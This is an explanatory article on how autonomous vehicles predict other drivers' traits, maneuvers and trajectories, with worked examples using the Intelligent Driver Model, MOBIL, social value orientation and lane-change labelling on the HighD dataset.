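# Behaviour, maneuver and trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles

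## What is predicted, and at which of three levels

An autonomous vehicle, called the ego vehicle, can make three levels of prediction about a nearby vehicle, called the target vehicle. General behaviour prediction covers the target driver's lasting or slowly changing traits, such as style and attention. Maneuver prediction covers the driver's next discrete action, such as a turn or a lane change. Trajectory prediction gives the target vehicle's position at each coming moment. A prediction at one level does not generally supply the others. For example, knowing that a car will probably turn off the road is not enough to determine whether it will be out of the way in four seconds.

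### From sensors to steering

Driving software traditionally works as a chain of steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) provide raw measurements. Perception software finds the objects in them, and tracking links the detections over time to estimate each object's position, speed and heading. Prediction extends those tracks into the future. The planner picks the ego vehicle's maneuver and path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Waymo (2024), the robotaxi company, describes its system in the same order, with perception of road users first, then prediction of their behaviour, then planning.

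Errors at one stage carry over to later stages. In *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications*, Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues (2019) give the example of a detector that assigns the same label to an ambulance and an ordinary car. The predictor then cannot model how the ambulance affects the vehicles around it.

Waymo, Tesla and Wayve no longer build the chain from hand-written parts. They train their systems end to end, so that an error in the final driving decision also adjusts the earlier stages. A system trained this way can still have separate stages. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network and not how many modules it has. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes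 a design in which one network fuses the sensor data and a second, which handles images and text, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car itself. A separate onboard layer then checks those trajectories. Tsui's slides *ML at Waymo* (2026) list "agent predictions" next to "driving actions" among the decoder's outputs, so at Waymo at least, the forecast of other road users is still a distinct output.

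The planner uses the forecast to reject paths that could end in a collision (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*). It cannot do this from present positions alone. *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) defines risk as the likelihood and severity of the damage that a vehicle may suffer in the future, and computing it requires a model of how the situation will develop.

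For example, the ego vehicle is waiting at the end of a side road to turn right onto the main road, in a country that drives on the right. It needs 4 s to join. A car approaches from the left, 50 m from the junction, at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), with its right indicator on. If that car turns into the side road, there is no conflict. If it goes straight on at constant speed, it arrives after 50/14 ≈ 3.6 s, when the ego vehicle is still pulling out in front of it. The junction is empty when the ego vehicle must decide whether to go, so a planner that used only present positions would not wait.

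Human drivers in Britain, who drive on the left, learn the mirror image of this case. Under Rule 170 in The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, a driver waiting at a junction should not assume that a vehicle coming from the right and signalling left will turn, but should "Wait and make sure". One reason, given in the Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, is that the other driver may have failed to cancel the indicator.

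### Hidden causes and visible results

The cleanest way to separate the levels comes from Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, who put 200 models of driver behaviour into one notation. Each driver $i$ has, at time $t$, a physical state $x_i^{(t)}$ (position, orientation, velocity) and an internal state $b_i^{(t)}$ (goals, traits, a mental picture of the surroundings). Traffic then unfolds in small time steps, and in each of them:

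1. The driver observes the surroundings, incompletely: $z_i \sim G_i(x_1, \dots, x_n)$.
2. The observation changes the driver's internal state: $b_i^{(t+1)} \sim H_i(b_i^{(t)}, z_i^{(t)})$.
3. The driver chooses a control action, such as braking or steering, according to a policy $\pi_i$ that depends only on the internal state: $u_i \sim \pi_i(b_i)$.
4. The car moves: $x_i^{(t+1)} \sim F_i(x_i^{(t)}, u_i^{(t)})$. This last step is mostly vehicle dynamics, which engineers can often model accurately.

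The ego vehicle can measure the physical state $x$ of other cars, with some error, but no sensor measures $b$. Everything a car does beyond coasting comes from $b$ through the policy $\pi$. Brown and colleagues include intentions and traits in $b$. Intentions are what a driver is trying to do, such as turn right or let someone in. Traits are whatever affects how the driver will do it, including skill, preferences, style, fatigue and distraction. One can equally treat traits as the parameters of $\pi$. A trajectory is the series of future physical states $x^{(t+1:t_f)}$, where $t_f$ is the end of the prediction horizon. Unlike intentions and traits, it can be observed once that time has passed.

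Traits and intentions already exist but have to be inferred because they can't be observed, whereas a trajectory has not happened yet. A maneuver involves both. The intention to turn is in $b$ now, but the turn itself is part of future $x$, and drivers sometimes change their minds. A classifier trained on recorded traffic usually learns from what cars went on to do, because the drivers' intentions were not recorded. Its output is then best understood as the probability that the maneuver will happen, even if a paper calls it "intention".

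### The three outputs

At the level of general behaviour, the output is a set of driver parameters. The standard example is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another car, whose five parameters are desired speed, desired time gap, minimum gap, maximum acceleration and comfortable deceleration. Other systems sort drivers into types. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) computes six statistics from a car's recent speed and acceleration, turns them into probabilities for three driving styles, and passes these to a module that predicts intentions. For the car at the junction, the output might be a desired speed of 15 m/s and a preference for gentle braking. This helps predict how the driver would react if the ego vehicle pulled out, but not whether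 the car will turn, since both calm and aggressive drivers turn where their route requires it.

A maneuver predictor outputs a probability for each action on a list. The list in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) has six entries, which combine three lateral actions (keep lane, change left, change right) with two longitudinal ones (normal driving, braking). The network estimates the lateral and longitudinal probabilities separately and multiplies them, so a 0.2 chance of a left lane change and a 0.3 chance of braking give a 0.06 chance of both. This list would be useless at the junction because it contains no turns. Mozaffari and colleagues consider it a general weakness of maneuver prediction that designers usually draw up the set of actions for one kind of road. With a suitable list, the output for the approaching car might be 0.9 for turning right and 0.1 for going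 straight (figures invented for illustration). The planner would still have no prediction of when the car will slow, how sharply, or where it will be after 4 s.

A trajectory predictor fills that gap with one position for each time step. Because the same past can lead to different futures, many predictors output several trajectories, or modes, each with a probability. Suppose, again for illustration, that a right turn here means slowing evenly to 5 m/s by the time the car reaches the junction. That takes a deceleration of about 1.7 m/s². The two modes then look like this:

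| Time from now | Distance to junction, going straight | Distance to junction, turning right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 50 m |
| 1 s | 36 m | 36.9 m |
| 2 s | 22 m | 25.4 m |
| 3 s | 8 m | 15.7 m |
| 4 s | 6 m past it | 7.7 m |

The planner can compare its own 4 s plan directly with these rows, so Brown and colleagues describe future positions as the variables with "the most direct influence" on the ego vehicle's planning. But after one second the two futures are still less than a metre apart, and they are even closer if the driver delays braking. The positions also don't show why a car is slowing. A car that slows at this rate may be about to turn, or its driver may have noticed the ego vehicle and decided to be careful, and the ego vehicle needs a different plan in each case.

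### Why the levels do not convert into each other

Anyone with a map can compute the maneuver from a complete trajectory. For example, if the last positions lie in the side road on the right, the car turned right. But the label "turns right" isn't enough to compute the trajectory, because it fits infinitely many trajectories that differ in speed and in how tightly the car turns. Finer labels narrow the range, and Mozaffari and colleagues suggest dividing lane changes into sharp and normal ones. However, each finer label needs enough examples in the training data, and even very fine labels don't give the car's position in metres.

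Inferring a maneuver from a trajectory is the easier direction, but it also requires a long enough trajectory. In both columns of the table, a prediction that stops at 3 s ends before the car reaches the junction, so the maneuver shows only as a difference in speed. Some maneuvers also involve more than one vehicle. Whether a driver yields, which Brown and colleagues class as a "configuration" intention, depends on who passes in front of whom, so inferring it requires the trajectories of both cars.

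Traits are much harder to recover. The IDM formula shows why:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ the gap to the car in front and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. The driver's five traits are the desired speed $v_0$, time gap $T$, minimum gap $s_0$, maximum acceleration $a$ and comfortable deceleration $b$ (a single number here, not the internal state). For a driver crawling in a queue at 5 m/s, changing the desired speed from 15 m/s to 30 m/s changes the bracket by about 0.01, which is too small for any tracker to detect. The desired speed will matter as soon as the road clears, but it hardly affects the car's present motion.

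Calibration studies run into this problem. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) fitted the IDM to drone recordings of stop-and-go traffic on German highways. For the same car driver, the estimated desired speed ranged from 15.6 to 29.6 m/s, depending on the statistical model used with the IDM formula. Treiber and Kesting (2014), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, used a 52 s city trajectory in which the driver accelerated freely, cruised, approached a standing car, followed, braked and stopped. This trajectory contained information about all five parameters. When they dropped the first 16 s, the data yielded only lower limits for desired speed and acceleration. On another recording, 300 s long, one fitting method gave a maximum acceleration of 0.51 m/s² and another about 1.4 m/s².

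The city trajectory also shows how a driver's intention can be mistaken for a trait. The driver sped up and closed the gap to the car ahead shortly before what was probably a planned lane change. Fitting the formula to that stretch alone would give a negative desired time gap, which no driver has.

In principle, one trajectory can reveal a driver's trait. Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, proved that with perfect measurements, the observed gap determines the parameters of the IDM and three similar models, at least among nearby values and except in special cases. With moderate measurement error, they found that each of the four models had distinct sets of parameters that produced almost the same motion. An ego vehicle's measurements also contain error, and it typically has a few seconds of data from a single situation. From the car at the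 junction, it may learn something about the driver's preferred speed on an open road but almost nothing about how closely that driver follows others.

A single occasion also cannot establish a driver's style, because style is a habit. *A review of research on driving styles and road safety* (Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a "habitual way of driving", meaning one that recurs across occasions.

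### One word, several meanings

The literature uses the word "behaviour" for every level of this scheme. Mozaffari and colleagues use it as a general term for both maneuver and trajectory, and note that other researchers treat it as a synonym for maneuver. Lefèvre and colleagues noticed the same habit in 2014 and chose "maneuver" for clarity, but the mixed usage has continued. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025), a technical report on a foundation model, defines "intent prediction" as forecasting "driving behaviors" and gives as an example whether the vehicle ahead will turn. Traffic psychology uses the word even more broadly. For Sagberg and colleagues, driving behaviour is everything a driver does, including mental operations, and style is the part that is habitual and differs between people. "Style" has no agreed definition either, according to *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024),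 although the competing definitions share the idea of a relatively stable set of habits. From here on, "general behaviour" means something a little wider than style, because it includes passing conditions such as distraction. Where a quoted author means something else by "behaviour", the difference is noted.

The published taxonomies classify different things. Mozaffari and colleagues sort predictors by output: maneuver intention, a single trajectory, several trajectories, or a map of which patches of road other vehicles will occupy. Their list does not include traits. Brown and colleagues include traits but found only 45 models that estimate them, compared with 107 for intentions and 137 for motion. Most of the 45 estimate traits as a step towards predicting motion. Recent work distinguishes between outputs but also connects them. For example, *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*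 (2026) treats maneuver intention and trajectory as two results that a model should couple.

Lefèvre and colleagues also speak of three levels, and it is tempting to match theirs with the three here. That would be a mistake. They rank models by what goes into them:

- A physics-based model extrapolates from the laws of motion, for example by holding speed and heading constant.
- A maneuver-based model adds a guess about what the driver intends, but treats each vehicle as if it were alone on the road.
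- An interaction-aware model also lets the vehicles' maneuvers depend on one another, for instance through priority rules.

All three can output a trajectory. A list of positions does not show how much reasoning about the driver went into it, so a planner that receives one also needs information about which kind of model produced it. In the junction example, the approaching car's predicted arrival in 3.6 s is a physics-based trajectory prediction, because it assumes only constant speed. Lefèvre and colleagues consider models of that type reliable for less than a second.

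## Predicting general behaviour: driving style, attention and cooperativeness

A constant-speed prediction is the same for every driver. To predict different behaviour for a cautious driver and a pushy one, a system has to express the difference in numbers and estimate those numbers from the car's motion so far.

### Traits as numbers

The most familiar set of numbers for describing driving style is the five parameters of the Intelligent Driver Model. The model calculates a car's acceleration as the sum of a speeding-up term, $a[1-(v/v_0)^4]$, and a braking term, $-a(s^*/s)^2$, where $s$ is the gap to the car in front and $s^*$ is the driver's desired gap. On an empty road, the braking term vanishes and the car accelerates until it reaches its desired speed $v_0$. Behind another car at a steady speed $v$, the desired gap is $s_0+vT$, and the two terms cancel at an actual gap of $(s_0+vT)/\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}$.

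Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, propose parameter values for four kinds of driver. The values are plausible settings for simulations, not measurements of real drivers. The last row follows from the formula for the steady gap.

| | Timid | Normal | Aggressive | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed $v_0$ | 100 km/h | 120 km/h | 140 km/h | 85 km/h |
| Time gap $T$ | 1.8 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
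| Standstill gap $s_0$ | 4 m | 2 m | 1 m | 4 m |
| Maximum acceleration $a$ | 1.0 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² |
| Comfortable deceleration $b$ | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Steady gap at 72 km/h | 47 m | 34 m | 22 m | 63 m |

*Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) originally used the model to reproduce jams on German freeways, not to predict individual cars, and for this purpose gave every simulated car the same parameters.

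The IDM covers only speeding up and slowing down. For lane changes, many simulations add a model called MOBIL (Minimising Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes), which contains a politeness factor $p$. As *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) sets it out, a driver changes lane if

$$G_{\text{self}} + p\,(G_{\text{new}} + G_{\text{old}}) > h$$

Each $G$ is the acceleration that the driver changing lane, the new follower or the old follower would gain from the change, with a loss counted as negative. The threshold $h$ rules out changes for a trivial gain. A separate condition forbids the change if the new follower would have to brake too hard. Suppose a change increases the driver's acceleration by 0.5 m/s², reduces the new follower's by 0.8 m/s² and leaves the old follower's unchanged, with a threshold of 0.2 m/s². A driver with $p=0$ changes lane, but one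 with $p=0.5$ stays, because 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.1, which is below the threshold. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) uses negative values of $p$ to describe aggressive drivers, for whom another driver's loss counts as a gain.

Politeness is hard to estimate from data. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) uses standard values from the literature for the MOBIL parameters because HighD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, contains too few lane changes to identify them reliably.

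A model can also represent a driver's preferences rather than their actions, usually with a reward function that is a weighted sum of features such as speed, distance from the lane centre and closeness to other cars. The weights represent the driver's traits. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates them by searching for weights under which the recorded driving is close to optimal.

Social value orientation (SVO) is a compact version of the same idea, borrowed from psychology. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write a driver's utility as

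$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the rewards to the driver and to the other party, and the angle $\varphi$ is the trait. An egoist has an angle near 0°, a prosocial driver near 45° and a pure altruist near 90°. At −45° the driver is competitive and wants to come out ahead of the other. If slowing down to let someone in costs a driver 1 unit of reward and gives the other driver 2, the sum is positive for angles between about 27° and 90°, so those drivers slow down.

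### From observed motion to an estimate

The system starts with a prior, the share of each kind of driver in the population. It then observes the car and calculates how probable that observation would be for each kind of driver. It multiplies the prior for each kind by this probability and rescales the results so they sum to one. This updated estimate becomes the prior for the next observation.

Take two of the types from the table, timid and aggressive, and suppose that 70% of drivers are timid and 30% aggressive. The target vehicle follows another car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a gap of 25 m, and the gap is neither opening nor closing. With these numbers, the IDM gives an acceleration of −1.83 m/s² for a timid driver, who would be braking to get more room, and +0.45 m/s² for an aggressive one. The ego vehicle measures an acceleration of 0. If real accelerations scatter around the formula's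 value with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the relative likelihoods are

$$e^{-1.83^2/2} \approx 0.19 \quad\text{(timid)}, \qquad e^{-0.45^2/2} \approx 0.90 \quad\text{(aggressive)}$$

One measurement raises the probability that the driver is aggressive from 0.30 to 0.3 × 0.90 / (0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.19) ≈ 0.67.

Successive readings from a tracker are not independent evidence of driving style. In *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, Zhang and Sun show that the differences between the IDM's acceleration and a real driver's persist from one moment to the next, so neighbouring readings largely repeat each other. They found it useful to take about the past five seconds of driving into account. One second of holding a short gap is therefore closer to one observation than to ten, even if the tracker delivers ten readings in that time. Counting each reading as fresh evidence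 would wrongly raise the odds on "aggressive" to about three million to one within that second.

### Fitting in advance or on the road

Engineers can estimate driver behaviour offline, before the system drives, or online, while the target vehicle is in view. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) describes the trade-off. Offline estimation can use large amounts of data and computing time, but it pools drivers and so misses the differences between them. Online estimation captures the individual driver but has little data and must finish quickly.

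Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction*. Their online method was a particle filter, which keeps a collection of candidate parameter values for each driver. At every time step, it predicts the car's next position from each candidate and gives more weight to candidates whose predictions were closer to the true position. It then redraws the collection, favouring those with more weight, and adds a little random variation so that the collection does not collapse onto one value too early. They estimated only the desired speed and a measure of how erratically the driver accelerates. They tested on 15 scenes from NGSIM, a US government set of recordings from Highway 101, and 15 from HighD, with 20 cars in each scene. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in position after 5 s.

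| Predictor | NGSIM | HighD |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, estimated online | 5.9 m | 8.0 m |
| IDM, fitted offline | 7.3 m | 35.1 m |
| IDM, recommended values | 27.8 m | 18.3 m |
| Neural network trained to imitate drivers | 10.4 m | 13.6 m |
| Constant speed | 6.2 m | 2.4 m |

Online estimation clearly beats offline fitting on the German data, because parameters fitted on one road can be badly wrong on another. The offline fit had a desired speed of 17.8 m/s (about 64 km/h), so a simulated car on a fast German highway would brake hard for no reason.

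The last row shows that assuming every car keeps its speed was about as accurate as estimating driver traits online on NGSIM, and far more accurate on HighD. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that they should also have estimated the gap parameters, which they left at default values. But they also seem to have fitted the filter to the same 5 s on which they scored it, which should have improved its results. The driver model did make interactions more plausible, since the constant-speed cars collided with each other in the NGSIM scenes and the IDM cars never did. The filter was also slow, taking 30 s on a desktop processor to work through 5 s of traffic.

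Some methods combine the two approaches. Zhang and Sun fit a hierarchical model in which each driver has individual parameters, drawn from a distribution shared by the whole population. With little data on a driver, the estimate stays near the population's values, and it moves away as data accumulates. *Strengthening the Case for a Bayesian Approach to Car-following Model Calibration* (2019) uses the same kind of model for drivers with few recordings. An ego vehicle that meets each driver for a few seconds also has little data on them.

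Even so, Brown and colleagues found that almost all the trait models in their survey keep a single value for each parameter rather than a distribution. This is partly because most researchers estimate traits only to complete a motion model, which needs one number per parameter to run. Standard fitting methods also return one best value. Using a distribution requires running the motion model again for each candidate, and the number of combinations multiplies with each additional car. For example, 20 cars with two possible types each make about a million combinations, although a system can sample from these.

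The saving comes with a loss of information. In the worked example, the average time gap, weighted by the updated probabilities, is about 1.26 s, which neither type of driver keeps. A planner that received only this average would prepare for a driver of neither type, and would have no indication that the estimate was still uncertain.

### Cooperativeness in 92 merges

Schwarting and colleagues ran an influential early test of SVO. They treated a highway merge as a game in which each driver picks the motion that maximises a personal utility, given what the others do. They learned the reward functions from NGSIM, then predicted the cars' paths in 92 merges into congested traffic. To estimate a driver's SVO, their system generated a trajectory for each candidate angle and checked which came closest to the real one.

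In the baseline, each driver treats the other cars as moving obstacles that keep their lanes. If the baseline's mean squared position error is set to 1.0, the game's error was 0.947 with purely egoistic drivers, 0.821 with the best constant angle for each driver in that encounter, and 0.753 when the angle could change during the encounter. The last result is a 25% reduction in squared error, or about 13% when the error is measured in metres.

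The gain is real, but it is weak evidence for a lasting trait, because the best predictions came from letting the "trait" vary within a single merge. In one example, the driver in the target lane is egoistic while leaving no room, becomes more prosocial while dropping back, and is egoistic again once the other car has merged. The estimate seems to reflect whether the driver is yielding at that moment more than the driver's character. Merging drivers were also estimated to be more competitive than the others (P < 0.002), but the same person merges on some occasions and drives in the through lane on others, so much of the difference probably comes from the role. This may not matter for predicting the next few seconds, but it does if a system stores the estimate and applies it to the next encounter.

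Recent work passes such estimates to neural networks. In *SocialTraj*, Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025) estimate the SVO of surrounding vehicles and feed it into a diffusion model, a network that generates trajectories by gradually removing noise. They report lower errors than earlier methods on NGSIM and HighD, and removing the changing SVO estimate reduced accuracy. Their method estimates a driver's trait as an intermediate step, as does the 2025 lane-change framework that sorts drivers into three styles before predicting their intentions. Both results support the idea that a summary of how someone has been driving is useful for prediction, but they do not establish that the summary would still fit the same driver on another road.

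"Style-aware" can also refer to the ego vehicle's own driving. *StyleDrive* (2025), for example, is a benchmark for models that adapt their driving to a given style label, so its scores don't measure how well a model predicts other people's behaviour.

### Probing for attention

Attention is difficult to estimate from observed driving, because attentive and distracted drivers may behave the same way until they have to react to something. In the worked example, a driver looking at a phone might also hold a 25 m gap without braking. The calculation would treat this as evidence of aggression, because it had no third type for distracted drivers.

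Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, let the ego vehicle make something happen. Their planner gives credit for actions that are likely to reduce its uncertainty about the driver, alongside the ordinary credit for avoiding collisions. In simulation this produced small test movements. The car edged towards the neighbouring lane, braked slightly in front of a follower, or inched into an intersection. An attentive driver reacts, and a distracted one carries on. The update uses the same rule as before, except that the probability of the driver's reaction now depends on what the ego vehicle has just done:

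$$b_{t+1}(\varphi) \propto b_t(\varphi)\; P(u_H \mid x_t, u_R, \varphi)$$

Here $b_t(\varphi)$ is the probability at time $t$ that the driver is in state $\varphi$, which is either attentive or distracted, not an SVO angle. $x_t$ is the position and motion of both cars, $u_R$ is the ego vehicle's action and $u_H$ is the driver's.

Eight people then drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Across all conditions, the system gave "attentive" an average probability of 0.66 when the person was attentive and 0.34 when the person was distracted. These are modest probabilities from a small group of drivers aged 21 to 26. The system distinguished the two states better when it made test movements than when it only watched. Such movements are risky, because they can involve braking in front of someone who may not be looking, although the planner did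 back off when distraction appeared likely. Sadigh and colleagues point out that they did not test whether people accept being probed, and that a defensive driver might turn aggressive in response.

They also assumed that attention stays fixed throughout the encounter. *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* (2022) instead models a driver who switches at random between attentive and distracted. Suppose that, in each second, an attentive driver has a 2% chance of becoming distracted and a distracted driver has a 20% chance of recovering (figures invented for illustration). A driver known to be distracted now then has a probability of about 0.35 of being distracted 5 s later and 0.17 of being distracted 10 s later. An estimate of attention therefore goes out of date within seconds, whereas a desired speed may last for the whole drive.

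### Judging an estimate without a visible truth

Researchers test predictions of traits such as driving style indirectly, because a trait can't be observed a few seconds later the way a vehicle's position can.

Psychologists measure SVO by asking people to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Such tests and questionnaires could show whether an SVO estimate from driving agrees with the driver's stable preference. Agreement would still not prove that the person drives according to that preference, since someone who shares points generously in a laboratory may not leave gaps for others on a motorway. This comparison is not possible for the 92 merges because NGSIM contains vehicle trajectories but no interviews with the drivers.

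Clustering algorithms group drivers without interviews, using statistics such as average gap and strength of braking, and the researcher then names the groups. Well-separated groups show that the recorded driving differs in a structured way. But common algorithms return as many groups as the researcher specifies, even if drivers form a continuum, and a group labelled "aggressive" may just contain the cars that were in dense traffic. The groups would be more convincing evidence of driving style if the same driver fell into the same group on different days. Overhead recordings like NGSIM and HighD can't be used to check this because they follow each car along one stretch of road.

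Most engineers, including Schwarting and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, test a trait estimate by whether it improves trajectory prediction. An improvement shows that the estimate is useful on those roads and over that prediction horizon. It doesn't show that the estimate measures cooperativeness, because any good summary of the car's recent motion might help equally. One could check by estimating a driver's angle in one encounter and using it, unchanged, in the next. If the benefit disappeared, the estimate was describing the encounter rather than the driver.

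Researchers can also set the ground truth themselves. Sadigh and colleagues knew which drivers were distracted because they had given those drivers a game to play on a phone. Schwarting and colleagues gave a driver in a simulated merge a social value orientation (SVO) of 80° and checked whether their method recovered it. The method recovered the value quickly while the two cars were competing for space, but its estimate was uncertain before that and drifted away afterwards. The simulation shows that the method works on drivers who follow its own model, but real drivers may not follow it.

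### Where trait estimates fail

The simulated merge points to the most common failure, which is having too little interaction from which to estimate cooperativeness. Even after following a car for a minute on an empty road, the ego vehicle has almost no evidence of how the other driver treats others, so its estimate consists mostly of the prior. The evidence comes from interaction, which tends to happen when the ego vehicle is already committed to the merge.

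Drivers' traits also change with circumstances. Kesting and colleagues cite observations that drivers leave longer gaps after sitting in congestion. In their model, the desired time gap grows by a factor of up to 1.8 in a jam and returns to normal with a time constant of 5 minutes. The time gap of the aggressive driver in the table would therefore grow from 1.0 s to as much as 1.8 s, which is the timid driver's value, and would still be about 1.3 s after five minutes on an open road. An ego vehicle that met this driver at the end of a jam would classify the driver as timid, and that estimate would become less accurate as the road cleared.

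When there is no time to observe a driver, the type of vehicle still supports some predictions. A loaded truck cannot accelerate like a car, and the law in most countries limits its speed. But the truck column in the table also includes a 2-second time gap, which depends on the driver. Zhang and Sun avoid separating the two by defining "driver behavior" as the combined result of driver and vehicle, and they are hard to tell apart from outside. However, a planner that assumes every truck follows at 63 m will be wrong about a truck driver who keeps 22 m. Overestimating the gap is worse than underestimating it, because the planner may try to use space that doesn't exist.

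That asymmetry suggests using trait estimates more readily to add caution than to reduce it. Suppose the ego vehicle considers pulling in 30 m ahead of the car from the worked example, at the same speed. The IDM predicts that a timid driver would brake at about 1 m/s² and an aggressive driver would accelerate into the gap at about 0.9 m/s². If the probability of "aggressive" is 0.67, the planner has good reason to look for a larger gap. If it were 0.2, the planner would have much less reason to accept a smaller gap, because wrongly accepting one would have worse consequences than a few seconds' delay. Trait estimates also improve the starting probabilities for other predictions, such as how readily this driver is likely to make room.

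The five parameters that describe a driver's style are not enough to predict where the car will be. At 20 m/s, an aggressive driver covers 40 m in the next 2 s by holding speed, or 34 m by braking at the comfortable rate of 3 m/s². The difference is longer than a typical car, yet both outcomes are consistent with the same parameters. The outcome depends on whether the driver is about to turn off, change lanes or carry straight on.

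## Predicting maneuvers: turns, lane changes and yielding

A maneuver predictor can only output maneuvers on a predefined list, so its designers must choose that list before training. The usual definition of a maneuver gives them little guidance. Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe maneuvers as short-term, goal-oriented decisions that a driver carries out through a continuous sequence of states. Overtaking fits this description, but so do its parts: moving left, accelerating and moving back.

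### Choosing the list

For junctions, designers usually list the routes a vehicle could take. *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (2025) lists five options at traffic lights: stopping, going through, turning left, turning right and making a U-turn. For highways, most lists have three options: keeping the lane, changing to the left and changing to the right.

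Longitudinal actions, such as braking or following another car, can happen during any of these, so some designers pair a lateral action with a longitudinal one, as in the six-entry highway list described earlier. *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* (Neis and Beyerer, 2024) reports the same approach in simulation work. *DriveFoundry* (2026) labels the ego vehicle's decisions this way, for example as a left turn combined with yielding.

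Other lists describe relations between vehicles. Brown and colleagues found models that predict which gap a merging car will enter or whether a driver in the through lane will let it in.

The list also needs rules for when each maneuver starts and ends. Neis and Beyerer note that some maneuvers end by themselves, while others continue indefinitely. A lane change ends once the car is in the new lane, but lane keeping can go on for as long as the car stays in its lane. They also separate intended maneuvers from unintended ones, such as those caused by fatigue. A tired driver who drifts towards the lane marking at first moves much like one who is changing lanes.

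### Cutting labels from recordings

De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, describe the labelling process for HighD:

1. Find every moment at which a car's lane number changes, which is when the centre of the car crosses the line.
2. Pick a random time before that moment, up to a maximum of 3 to 6 s. Cut out the 1 to 3 s of motion that end there, and label this window "left" or "right".
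3. From each recorded track, cut one window that contains no crossing and has none coming up within the maximum time. Label it "keep lane".
4. Discard surplus "keep lane" windows at random until there are as many of them as lane changes.

Other researchers place the start of a lane change earlier. *Multi-scenario highway lane-change intention prediction* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the point when the car is at least 0.2 m off the centre of its lane and then keeps drifting the same way for at least half a second.

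The choice affects how difficult the task is. Suppose a car drifts sideways from the centre of a 3.75 m wide lane at a steady 0.7 m/s. It passes the 0.2 m mark about 2.4 s before its centre reaches the line. One second before the crossing, the car is already 1.2 m off centre, so a predictor only has to recognise a lane change that is under way. One second before the 0.2 m mark, the car has not started to move over, so the predictor has to anticipate the lane change.

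This also helps to explain why accuracy falls as the maximum time before the crossing grows. For a car like this one, about 80% of the windows cut at random from the last 3 s before the crossing end after the drift has passed 0.2 m, compared with about 40% for the last 6 s. Given 1 s of past motion, one of De Cristofaro and colleagues' networks was right 96.2% of the time at a maximum of 3 s and 85.2% at 6 s.

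*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) provides more direct evidence that much of the signal comes from sideways motion. It tested models on HighD that predicted whether a car would cross into another lane within the next 4 s. A model that used only the car's own forward and sideways speed and acceleration reached 91.0% accuracy, averaged over the three classes. The best model also used the gaps to six neighbouring cars and their relative speeds, and reached 94.5%.

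A vehicle's maneuver at a junction can be labelled from the geometry of its path. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) uses two unit vectors, one pointing from the vehicle's first recorded position to the stop line and the other from the stop line to its last position. Their cross product is near 0 for a straight path and near 1 or −1 for a right-angled turn, and its sign gives the direction of the turn. Thresholds between these values separate left, right and straight. However, a long U-turn also gives a value near 0, so the cross product alone cannot distinguish it from driving straight.

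Researchers often exclude difficult cases when segmenting the data. Shi and colleagues excluded tracks with both a left and a right lane change within the prediction horizon. This makes the labels cleaner but removes drivers who moved over and came back, who are among the hardest to predict.

### From prototypes to transformers

The simplest method compares a car's motion with stored examples of each maneuver and chooses the closest match. The examples can be single trajectories or distributions of them. *Ground Plane Projection for Improved Traffic Analytics at Intersections* (2025) uses this method to count turning cars in video. It collects reliable example tracks for each turning movement and converts them into a map of how likely that movement is to produce each position. It then scores each movement by multiplying the likelihoods along a new track. This works well for counting because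 the whole track is available. A planner has to predict the maneuver while the car is still approaching, when the tracks for turning and going straight largely overlap.

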